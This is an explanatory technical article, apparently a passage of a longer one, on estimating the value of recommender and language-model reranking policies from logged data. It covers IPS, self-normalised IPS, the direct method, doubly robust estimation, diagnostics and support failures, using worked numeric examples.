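# Off-policy evaluation of recommender policies and language-model rerankers from logged data: what can and cannot be estimated

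## What does it mean to evaluate a ranker from old logs?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule collected. In a recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts a person sees, the decision rule is a ranker. The data are the platform's records of what it showed and how people responded. A platform could instead compare a new ranker with the old one directly by running an A/B test, which sends a random share of users to the new ranker and leaves the rest on the old one. But large platforms build more rankers than they can test this way. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes using offline evaluation in advertising systems to catch bad models before they reach users and to decide which of the others get the limited live-test slots.

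### One request, from history to click

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the example of a streaming service's home page with one prominent slot that might hold a playlist, a podcast or an audiobook. When a user opens such a page, the platform looks up that user's history, an ordered list of past plays. Running a computationally heavy model over the entire catalogue would take too long, so a fast candidate generator first picks a small pool. For example, in the book data that Lyu and Xia (2026) used in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, the catalogue has 495,063 titles and the reranker receives between 20 and 200 of them. The reranker orders the pool, the page shows the top of that order, and the platform records what it showed and whether the user played it.

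Real pipelines often apply auctions, filters or business rules after the reranker. These can change the list, so users may respond to a different list from the one the ranker produced. Malmir and colleagues point out that the logs may omit these steps.

A sequential recommender uses the order of a user's history. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a standard example. SASRec condenses the user's most recent items, up to a fixed maximum, into one vector using self-attention, the Transformer mechanism that learns how much weight to give each earlier item. It then scores every item in the catalogue as the possible next one by taking the inner product of this vector and the item's own vector. Sorting the items by score gives the recommendations. The model is trained to predict each item in past sequences from the items before it, without regard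 to what the platform had shown or left out.

A prompted language model takes text instead. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, framed the task as ranking a set of retrieved candidates given the user's history. In Lyu and Xia's experiments the prompt lists the user's last ten items and describes each item by its title, categories and up to 250 characters of description. Their rerankers come in two forms:

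- A pointwise reranker judges one candidate at a time. Lyu and Xia read off the model's logits (the raw scores it assigns to possible next tokens) for "yes, this user will choose it next", $z_1$, and for "no", $z_0$. The candidate's score is $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_0}+e^{z_1})$. A pool of 200 needs 200 such judgements.
- A listwise reranker receives the whole pool in one prompt, with a label on each candidate. With the Qwen2.5 models, Lyu and Xia took the logits of the labels as scores. The hosted GPT-6 models expose only a few of the top token probabilities, so there they had the model write out a complete ordering, which comes with no scores at all.

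Language-model rerankers are already in use. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a feature of Threads, Meta's social network, that turns a request such as "more NBA news" into a retrieval plan and can pass the resulting candidates through a language model.

The output of a listwise language-model reranker depends on the order in which the prompt lists the candidates, even though a candidate pool has no natural order. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three open models the same 25 candidates in 20 different orders. They compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without any correction, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70. The way the platform orders candidates in the prompt is therefore part of the ranker being evaluated,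 and a description of the ranker is incomplete without it.

### From scores to a policy

Off-policy evaluation assesses a policy $\pi$, which is a rule that assigns, in each context, a probability to each item or list it might show. A table of scores becomes a policy only when combined with a rule for choosing what to show. The simplest rule always shows the top-scoring item. The resulting policy is deterministic because it gives that item probability 1 and every other item probability 0.

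The usual alternative is to sample. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn both SASRec and prompted language models into policies this way, giving item $a$ with score $\ell(a)$ the probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell(a')/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the items still available and $T$ is the temperature. Take three items with scores 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ the top item appears with probability 0.67. At $T=0.5$ that rises to 0.87, at $T=2$ it falls to 0.51, and as $T$ approaches zero the rule becomes "always show the top item". To fill a list, the system draws one item, removes it, and draws again from the rest; with fixed scores this is Plackett–Luce sampling. One trained model thus yields a whole family of policies, and they need not perform equally well. "How good is SASRec?" has no answer in this framework until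 the temperature, or the top-item rule, is fixed.

In a logged decision, the context $x$ is the information available to the system, including the user, the history, the time of day and, for a reranker, the candidate pool. The action $a$ is the item or list the system shows. The reward is a response that matters to the platform, such as a click, minutes watched or a sale, and $r(x,a)$ is the average reward when the system shows $a$ in context $x$. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the one that was running when the data was collected, and the target policy, $\pi$, is the new one to be evaluated. The propensity, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, is the probability that the logging policy chooses the logged action $a$ in context $x$.

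The policy value is the average reward users would produce if the platform deployed the policy:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big]$$

To calculate a policy's value, we weight each action's average reward in a given context by how often the policy would take that action there, sum over actions, and then average over contexts. When the action is a whole list, the reward is usually a sum over its positions. For example, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, add up the sales or viewing time that follows from clicks at each position.

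The formula assumes that the reward depends only on the action taken in that context. Douglas and colleagues find this reasonable for a single home-page slot but warn that it may fail in feeds with several slots, or where users influence one another. The formula also takes the choice of reward as given. Wang and colleagues observe that clicks and sessions do not necessarily measure whether people got what they wanted. A policy can have a high value when the reward is clicks and a low value under another reward, and off-policy evaluation cannot determine which reward to use.

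### The response nobody recorded

Averaging the rewards in the log estimates the value of the logging policy. Evaluating any other policy is harder because the log records only how each user responded to what the platform showed on each occasion. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, frame the difficulty as the counterfactual question of what would have happened under a different policy. Where the new ranker would have made a different choice, the log doesn't show how the user would have responded. The evaluator has to estimate that response from similar occasions, by reweighting them or by fitting a model of the rewards.

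The usual offline test of a recommender avoids this problem by measuring how well the model recovers known interactions. The tester hides some of each user's interactions, often the last one, has the model rank the candidates, and checks where the hidden items appear. Recall@K is the share of hidden items that appear in the top K. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards placing them higher within the top K. With a single hidden item, NDCG@K equals $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ if the item is in the top K, which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

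Lyu and Xia test their rerankers in this way. Each pool contains the hidden item and between 19 and 199 others that SASRec had also ranked highly for that user. All the others count as misses, even though the user may never have come across some of them and might have preferred them to the hidden item. The results are sound evidence of how well a reranker predicts the next recorded interaction, but they do not show that users would be happier with the reranker that scores best.

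A two-item example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose all visitors are alike and the log covers 1,000 visits.

| | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks per showing | Share of all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 900 | 90 | 0.10 | 82% |
| Item B | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 18% |

A ranker with higher accuracy on held-out clicks can get fewer clicks when deployed. For example, a policy that always shows A has a Recall@1 of 82% on held-out clicks, while one that always shows B has 18%. But their policy values, or expected click rates, are 0.10 and 0.20, so choosing by held-out accuracy would select the policy that gets half as many clicks.

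The reason is visible in the algebra. A held-out test registers a hit when the old system showed an item, the user clicked it, and the new policy picks the same item. For click rewards, Recall@1 is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\, \pi(a \mid x)\big]}{V(\pi_0)}$$

The numerator is the formula for $V(\pi)$ with an extra factor, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so each item's reward is weighted by how often the old system showed it. If the old system had chosen uniformly at random from a pool of constant size, this factor would be constant and the two measures would rank policies identically. But production rankers mostly show items they already score highly, so a test on their clicks favours new rankers that make similar choices.

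The log in the table contains enough information to correct the error. For example, inverse propensity scoring weights each of the 20 clicks on B by $1/0.1 = 10$, which gives $200/1000 = 0.20$. If the old system had shown A every time, "always show B" would get a recall of zero simply because B was never shown, and we couldn't tell from the log whether its true value was, say, 0.02 or 0.50.

Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, compared rankings of recommenders on two real datasets with unusually complete test sets. In KuaiRec, a video dataset, about 1,400 users gave feedback on every one of about 3,300 videos. In Coat, a clothing dataset, 290 users each rated 16 randomly chosen items. Que and colleagues trained several recommenders on the ordinary, exposure-biased records and ranked them twice, by held-out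 interactions and by these test sets. On KuaiRec the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.26 for Recall@20 and 0.12 for NDCG@20. On Coat it was 0.24 for Recall@3 and −0.76 for NDCG@3, close to a reversal. The comparisons are small and the individual figures are noisy, especially Coat's. None of the positive correlations for held-out testing reached statistical significance, so they give little support for using it to decide which model is better.

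Several other papers from 2026 explicitly distinguish the two quantities. Malmir and colleagues note that log-loss and similar scores measure accuracy on logged data and do not estimate the value of the actions a new policy would take. Wang and colleagues state that items a user never saw are not valid negatives, and they report relevance and behaviour as separate results. In a randomised comparison on Threads, an automated judge rated 2.8% of the judged items irrelevant with the language-model reranker, compared with 4.8% without it. Users' sessions rose by 4 to 9% in the week after they made a request, but the paper does not attribute that rise to the feature because users chose when to make requests.

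The terms "reward" and "policy value" can mislead here. *RAISE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both in studying when a recommender should use a language model to interpret a user's intent, but its reward is an NDCG score against historical records. Two rankings can be scored against the same old click, so each user has one "reward" with the language model and another without it, even though no user can respond to two different pages on the same occasion. Yuan and colleagues say plainly that such offline contrasts need separate validation in deployment.

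### One value, a difference, or a winner

An evaluator may want the value of a single policy, the difference between two policies, or the best of several. An estimate can be accurate enough for one of these purposes but not for another. Suppose two rankers have true values of 0.12 and 0.13, and an estimator overstates both by 0.03. The estimated difference is still correct, and the better ranker still ranks first. Suppose instead that the estimator overstates the weaker ranker by 0.02 and gets the stronger one exactly right. Both estimates are now closer to the truth, but the platform launches the worse ranker because its estimated value is 0.14 and the better one's is 0.13. Malmir and colleagues similarly point out that a reward model's bias can distort the order of candidates when it varies from one candidate to another.

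Forecasting revenue requires an estimate of a policy's value, but deciding whether to replace the current system requires only the difference in value between the two policies. Estimating both from the same records helps because errors common to both cancel. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), Pinterest trains on 14 days of exploration logs, then estimates the values of the production policy and each candidate on the same 7 later days and compares them by subtraction.

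Choosing among many candidate policies requires another set of metrics. Xie and colleagues score value estimates by their root-mean-square error. For selection, they report how often they pick the best policy, how well the estimated order matches the true one, and the regret, which is the value lost by deploying the chosen policy instead of the best.

Choosing the ranker with the highest estimate also biases that estimate upward, because the winner tends to be one whose errors happened to be favourable. Yuan and colleagues found this effect when selecting users instead of rankers. A group they had picked for its high rewards showed a gain of 0.0097 when they scored it on those same rewards, and −0.0002 when they scored it independently. A platform that picks the best of twenty rankers on one log therefore needs fresh data to learn how good the winner is.

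## How do the standard estimators work, and how precise are they?

An evaluator can reweight the logged responses, model the rewards, or combine the two. A small example shows the difference. Three items have click rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and all visitors are alike. The old ranker mostly shows the item with the lowest click rate, and the new one mostly shows the item with the highest. The last two columns give the average counts for a log of 10,000 visits.

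| Item | Click rate | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 6,000 | 600 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 3,000 | 600 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 1,000 | 300 |

The logging policy's value is 0.15 and the target policy's is 0.25. The evaluator wants to estimate the 0.25 from the log and both policies' probabilities, without knowing the true click rates.

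### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) goes back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. It starts from the definition of the policy value, then multiplies and divides each term by the propensity:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over decisions drawn from the logging policy, and the log is a sample of such decisions. Taking the average over the $n$ logged records gives the estimator:

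$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

Dividing by the propensity requires support, meaning that every action the target policy might take must have a positive probability under the logging policy (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, 2024). The propensity must also be the actual probability with which the system chose the action. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) warns that small errors matter most when this probability is near zero. For example, recording 0.08 instead of 0.10 for item C would raise the estimate to 0.295, while an error of the same size on item A would change it by less than 0.001.

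When both conditions hold, IPS is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible logs equals the true value. The counts in the table give $600/6+600+300\times 6=2{,}500$ weighted clicks, or 0.25 per visit.

A single log will not match those counts exactly. The standard error, the typical variation in the estimate from one log to another, is 0.0104, compared with the 0.0043 that a live run of the target policy on 10,000 visits would have. Almost all of the difference comes from item C, because the number of clicks on C varies by about 17 between logs of this size and each click counts six times. IPS would need a log of about 58,000 visits to match the precision of the live run.

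### Self-normalised IPS

Part of this error comes from luck in how often the old ranker happened to show each item. Suppose it showed C 1,050 times and A 5,950 times, with click rates unchanged. IPS would then give 0.259. But the weights would also add up to 10,292 instead of the expected 10,000, so the evaluator can tell that the log contains too many heavily weighted records. Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

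$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The self-normalized estimator gives 0.252 on this log, with a standard error of about 0.0090. It was already familiar from simulation work when Swaminathan and Joachims applied it to logged user responses in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. It requires the same support as IPS, but the propensities only have to be correct up to a common factor, which cancels. Because the estimator is a ratio of two random quantities, it has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

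Self-normalised IPS estimates always stay within the range of the observed rewards, but plain IPS estimates can fall outside it. For example, from a log of ten visits with two clicks on item C, plain IPS would estimate a click rate of at least 1.2.

This matters most when someone picks a policy using the same log that evaluates it. Swaminathan and Joachims consider $k$ types of user, $k$ items and a logging policy that chooses uniformly. A matching item earns 2 and any other item earns 1. If no type of user appears twice in the log, some policy makes exactly the choices in the log. Its weights are all $k$, so with 1,000 items IPS would estimate its value at 1,000 or more, although no policy can be worth more than 2. Self-normalisation keeps the estimate between 1 and 2, but the estimate is still biased. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states the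 general requirement that the target policy must not depend on the records used to evaluate it.

### The direct method

The direct method needs no propensities. The evaluator fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the logged rewards and averages its predictions for the choices the target policy would make:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

The direct method's bias is the model's average error on those choices. In the three-item example, the model could use each item's observed click rate, and the direct method would then be unbiased, with a standard error of 0.0090. A real catalogue has too many combinations of users and items to estimate each click rate separately, so the model has to generalise from some combinations to others.

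At the other extreme, suppose the model predicts the overall click rate, 0.15, for every item. The direct method would then estimate the target policy's value as 0.15, with a standard error of only 0.0036 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.143 to 0.157, far from the true value of 0.25. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) describe a less obvious version of this problem in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. People usually fit the reward model without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate for choices that policy rarely makes and inaccurate for those it makes often.

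### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the logged rewards to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

With the crude model that predicts 0.15 for everything, the correction averages 0.10 and brings the estimate back to 0.25. The idea had a long history in statistics before Dudík and colleagues applied it to policy evaluation. They derived the bias as the target policy's average of

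$$\Big(1-\frac{\text{true propensity}}{\text{recorded propensity}}\Big)\times\big(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big)$$

Because this is a product, the bias is zero if either the propensities or the reward model is exact. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is usually small. For example, suppose the log records a propensity of 0.08 for item C when the true value is 0.10, and the model predicts a click rate of 0.35 when the true rate is 0.30. IPS is then too high by 0.045 and the direct method by 0.03, while the doubly robust estimator is too low by 0.0075. The result assumes that the evaluator fitted the reward model on separate records, for example by splitting the log.

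For the three-item example, with correct propensities and 10,000 records, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Live run of the target policy | 0.25 | 0.0043 |
| IPS | 0.25 | 0.0104 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.25 | 0.0090 |
| Direct method, separate click rate for each item | 0.25 | 0.0090 |
| Direct method, 0.15 for every item | 0.15 | 0.0036 |
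| Doubly robust, 0.15 for every item | 0.25 | 0.0094 |
| Doubly robust, exact click rates | 0.25 | 0.0090 |

None of the estimators centred on 0.25 gets below 0.0090, even when the doubly robust estimator has a perfect model. This is because the target policy's value depends mainly on item C's click rate, and the log contains only about 1,000 showings of C. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) makes the related point that the doubly robust estimator reduces variance mainly through its reward predictions and does not reduce the variance from the weights themselves.

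A poor model can increase the variance. If it predicted 0.8 for every item, the doubly robust standard error would be 0.0123, higher than that of IPS. Gupta and colleagues replace the model with a single constant and derive the value that minimises the variance. In the example, this value is about 0.31 and reduces the standard error to 0.0090. In their simulations, the method had lower errors than self-normalised IPS and the usual doubly robust estimator.

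### Which estimator wins on real data?

The fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN ran two policies side by side for a week. One chose items at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which favours items that past clicks suggest are best. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released both logs. Researchers can therefore use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then check the estimate against the other policy's own log.

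In the largest campaign, the random policy had a click rate of 0.35%. When this rate was estimated from 10,000 records of the Thompson sampling log, the typical error was 0.08 percentage points for the direct method and 0.19 for IPS. With 300,000 records, the error was 0.10 points for the direct method and 0.05 for IPS. More data reduced the noise in IPS but could not remove the bias of the direct method's reward model. The doubly robust estimator did about as well as IPS on the larger log and slightly worse on the women's campaign.

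The best estimator thus depends on the size of the log and on the quality of the reward model, and an evaluator usually cannot measure the latter. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, proposes combining several estimators instead of choosing one. Call the separate estimates $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_K$, and let $P$ be the inverse of the matrix of their estimated variances and covariances. The combined estimate is

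$$\hat V=\sum_{k=1}^K c_k\hat V_k,\qquad c_k=\frac{\sum_j P_{jk}}{\sum_{j,l}P_{jl}}$$

The weights $c_k$ add up to 1, and some of them can be negative. The combination has the lowest variance of any weighted average of the same estimates. If every estimate is unbiased and the covariances are known, the combination is also unbiased and at least as precise as the most precise estimate.

Jeunen tested this on the ZOZOTOWN men's campaign, using the random policy's log to estimate the value of the Thompson sampling policy. The inputs were self-normalised IPS, the doubly robust estimator and IPS with the best constant. The combined confidence interval contained the true value and was 47% as wide as that of the doubly robust estimator, the most precise of the three. Narrowing the doubly robust interval that much by adding data would take more than four times as many records. The gains were smaller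 on the other campaigns, and one interval containing the true value is weak evidence that such intervals contain it as often as they should.

In Jeunen's simulations, the combination usually performed well when the direct method was among its inputs, but at around a million records it gave too much weight to the direct method's precise but biased estimate. Without the direct method, it was barely better than IPS with the best constant. This may be because several estimators were already close to the best precision the log allowed, as in the three-item example, so combining them could add little.

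### Effective sample size

The weights alone give a rough idea of how much precision the evaluator loses by not running a live test. The effective sample size is meant to be the number of live visits that would give the same precision as the weighted log. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace how the usual formula follows from this definition after several approximations:

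$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)}\approx\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the three-item example, the mean square of the weights is $0.6/36+0.3+0.1\times36\approx3.92$, so the effective sample size is about 2,550, or a quarter of the log.

The formula contains no rewards, so it can only be approximate. In the example, the effective sample size is 2,550, but self-normalised IPS is as precise as about 2,300 live visits, and plain IPS is as precise as about 1,700. Swapping the click rates of A and C would leave the effective sample size unchanged but make self-normalised IPS as precise as about 3,300 live visits. More seriously, as Elvira and colleagues point out, the formula never gives less than 1, so it cannot show that an estimator has infinite variance. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one doesn't guarantee that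 the estimate is precise.

### Clipping and shrinkage

If a few large weights cause most of the variance, the evaluator can clip them by replacing each weight $w$ with $\min(w,M)$ for some cap $M$. Clipping lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which is downward when rewards cannot be negative.

In the three-item example, a cap of 5 affects only item C and lowers the average estimate from 0.25 to 0.22. With 100 records, the cap reduces the typical error (the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance) from 0.104 to 0.092. With 10,000 records, it raises the error from 0.010 to 0.031, because there is little variance left to reduce and the cap still adds the same bias. The cap should therefore rise as the log grows.

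Shrinkage reduces weights gradually. One form replaces $w$ with $\tau w/(w^2+\tau)$. With $\tau=100$, a weight of 1 becomes 0.99, a weight of 6 becomes 4.4 and a weight of 50 becomes 1.9. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) derives shrunken weights by minimising a bound on the mean squared error and uses them in the doubly robust correction. In Saito and colleagues' benchmark with 300,000 records, a version of this estimator gave the most accurate estimates of the random policy's click rate in all three campaigns.

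Choosing how much to shrink is difficult. In the largest campaign, the error ranged from 0.025 to 0.096 percentage points depending on the setting, and automatic tuning chose a setting with an error of 0.032. *Double Clipping* (2023) proposes a second clip to offset the downward bias of the first, but gives no method for choosing the two constants.

### Confidence intervals and heavy tails

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For IPS in the three-item example, this gives $0.25\pm0.020$, which is enough to show that the target policy's value is higher than the logging policy's 0.15. The interval is based on a normal approximation to the average of many weighted rewards, which is reasonable when no weight exceeds 6 and the log has 10,000 records.

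With heavy-tailed weights, a few extremely rare records account for a large share of the total. Most logs contain none of them, so the estimate is usually too low. The standard error is usually too low as well, because the evaluator calculates it from the same records. When a log does contain one of the rare records, both the estimate and the standard error jump.

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, found this in logs from the advertising company Criteo, which had filled banners with between one and six randomly drawn products. The probability of a whole banner is a product of several probabilities, so it can be tiny. They averaged the weights for a uniformly random target policy, which should come to 1. For five-product banners the average was 0.373, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.115, so the interval fell far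 below 1 despite millions of records. For the same policy, IPS estimated 59 clicks per 10,000 banners and self-normalised IPS estimated 157, which shows that neither estimate was reliable.

Estimates can be imprecise even for banners that show a single product. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) reports estimates of 44.7 ± 2.1 and 52.6 ± 18.7 clicks per 10,000 for a uniformly random policy on two parts of the Criteo data. The second interval is much wider because of a single record with a weight of 49,000.

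Some methods produce intervals without assuming a normal distribution. Dudík and colleagues give a bound that holds for any sample size if the largest possible weight is known. For IPS in the three-item example, it gives ±0.047, more than twice the width of the normal interval. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) constructs a lower bound on a policy's value from self-normalised IPS, which is useful when the main concern is to avoid launching a worse policy.

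Clipping makes the normal approximation more reliable, but the interval is then for the clipped estimator's expected value, which can differ from the policy's true value. With a cap of 5 and 10,000 records, the interval would run from about 0.203 to 0.237 and exclude the true value of 0.25.

The log-sum-exponential estimator is a recent alternative to clipping. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, define it as

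$$\hat V_{\text{LSE}}=\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_i r_i}\Big),\qquad \lambda<0$$

Because $\lambda$ is negative, the exponential term for a very large weighted reward is almost zero, so a single extreme record has little influence. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the estimator becomes ordinary IPS.

Behnamnia and colleagues simulated a problem with one context, normally distributed actions and a steeply rising reward. They ran it 10,000 times with 1,000 records each. In the setting with the heavier tail, the new estimator had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 133.5 for self-normalised IPS. Clipped IPS had an error of 133.7 and almost no bias, which suggests that its cap was too high to have much effect. A fairer comparison may be with logarithmic smoothing, which also limits the effect of large weighted rewards and had an error of 0.78.

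The new estimator achieves this in exchange for a downward bias. In a separate test with a heavy-tailed variable whose true mean was 1, and with $\lambda$ fixed at −0.1, its estimate was about 0.16 too low with both 10 and 10,000 draws. The bias disappears only if $\lambda$ moves towards zero as the log grows. In the three-item example, where no weight exceeds 6, the same setting would give an estimate of 0.204 however long the log became. The method is therefore most useful when the weighted rewards are heavy-tailed.

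### Do the weights average 1?

If the propensities are correct and the support condition holds, the importance weights of any target policy have an expected value of 1, so the evaluator can check whether their average in the log is close to 1. In the three-item example with 10,000 records, the average should fall between about 0.97 and 1.03 in 95% of logs.

The check is most informative with target policies chosen for the purpose. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) uses a uniformly random policy and a set of policies that each always pick one particular item. Suppose the log of the three-item example records propensities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the system showed the items with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, perhaps because a later filter removed C half the time. The average weight would be 1.2 for "always A" and 0.5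 for "always C".

In London and Joachims's simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, the tests rarely missed an action that was unavailable to the logging policy on at least 10% of records. But testing each item separately raises the number of false alarms, so a platform with a large catalogue would have to allow for that.

A faulty log can still produce an average weight near 1. In the same faulty log, if the target policy shows the three items with the recorded logging probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every weight is 1, and so is the average. But IPS gives 0.15, while the policy's true value is 0.17. More generally, the check has little power when the target policy resembles the recorded logging policy, as a modest update to a ranker often does.

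An average far from 1 can also be hard to interpret. The Criteo average of 0.373 reflected heavy tails, but a faulty log could have produced the same number. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) notes that there is no precise guideline for how far the average must be from 1 before an evaluator should reject an estimate.

The check also does not use the rewards, so it cannot detect errors in the recorded clicks or a poorly fitting reward model. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, study a case where the evaluator must learn the propensities from the log, but the log omits something that influenced both what the system showed and how users responded. In their simulations, the resulting estimates could be severely biased without existing diagnostics revealing it.

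## What can no estimator recover from the log?

All the weighting methods above require support, meaning that every item the new ranker might show must have had some chance of appearing under the old one. Real logs often fail this condition. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that the logging policy may support only a small percentage of the items in a large film or music catalogue.

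This example has the same three items and the same new ranker, but the old ranker never showed item C and split all its visits between A and B.

| Item | Click rate | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | unknown | 0 | 0.6 | undefined |

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose two worlds differ only in how users respond to C. Nobody clicks on it in the first, and everybody does in the second. The log contains only records of A and B, whose display probabilities and click rates are the same in both worlds, so any given log is equally likely in either. An estimator is a calculation on the log, so it gives the same answer for that log in both. But the target policy's value is 0.07 in the first world and 0.67 in the second. That value is therefore not identifiable from the log,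 and any estimate of it will be wrong by at least 0.30 in one of the worlds, however long the log is.

A log can leave a new policy's value undetermined even if the old policy showed every item often. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, prove this with an example that has two items and two equally common types of visitor. The old policy shows item 0 to type 0 and item 1 to type 1, so each item appears on half of all visits. The new policy swaps them. In the log, type 0 never clicks on item 0, type 1 always clicks on item 1, and neither type sees the other item. The same log is therefore consistent with nobody clicking under the new policy, which gives it a value of 0, and with everybody clicking, which gives it a value of 1.

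Support therefore has to hold in every context. A ranker that always shows its top-scoring item supports only one item per context, although randomness in users' clicks can partly make up for this in ranked lists. When the context includes a user's whole history, most contexts occur only once, so an evaluator needs the old ranker's probabilities to check support and cannot rely on counting how often each item appeared.

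### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

With unlimited data, IPS in the three-item example gives $0.1\times0.10+0.3\times0.20=0.07$. Self-normalised IPS divides this by the average weight, 0.4, and gives 0.175. The old policy earns 0.133, so a platform would keep the old ranker if it relied on IPS and launch the new one if it relied on self-normalised IPS. The new ranker is better only if C's click rate is above 0.106, and the log contains no information about that rate.

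The two estimators differ because using IPS amounts to assuming that nobody clicks on C, while using self-normalised IPS amounts to assuming that C's click rate is 0.175, the average for the target policy's other choices.

Without full support, the value IPS converges to also depends on how the platform codes rewards. Suppose it subtracts 1 from every reward, recording a click as 0 and a missed click as −1. Adding 1 to the estimate should then recover the original answer, and with full support it would do so on average. Here IPS converges to −0.33, and adding 1 gives 0.67, which is the top of the possible range rather than the bottom. This happens because IPS still counts the dropped term as zero, which is now the best possible reward.

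Sachdeva and colleagues show how badly this can mislead a platform that picks the policy with the highest IPS estimate. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy makes 60% of its choices outside the support and each of those earns −1, IPS omits those rewards and rates the two policies equally, even with infinite data. In general, the loss from choosing this way can be as large as the range of rewards times the largest unsupported probability among the candidate policies.

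Some of the usual warning signs are absent when the old ranker never shows C. With 10,000 records, the 95% interval for IPS in the three-item example is about 0.07 ± 0.004. The effective sample size is about 5,600, compared with 2,550 in the earlier example, where the old ranker did show C. The interval is narrow and the effective sample size is large because C contributes no records and so no large weights.

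Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected value of the average weight equals 1 minus the probability the target policy gives to unsupported items. In the example, the average will be close to 0.40, and 10,000 records are enough to estimate it to within about 0.01. So if the recorded propensities are correct and the weights are not too heavy-tailed, the log can be used to estimate how often the target policy would choose unsupported items, but not how much reward those choices would bring.

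### What the log still determines

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the policy value in two:

$$V(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big]}_{\text{supported part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big]}_{\text{unsupported part}}$$

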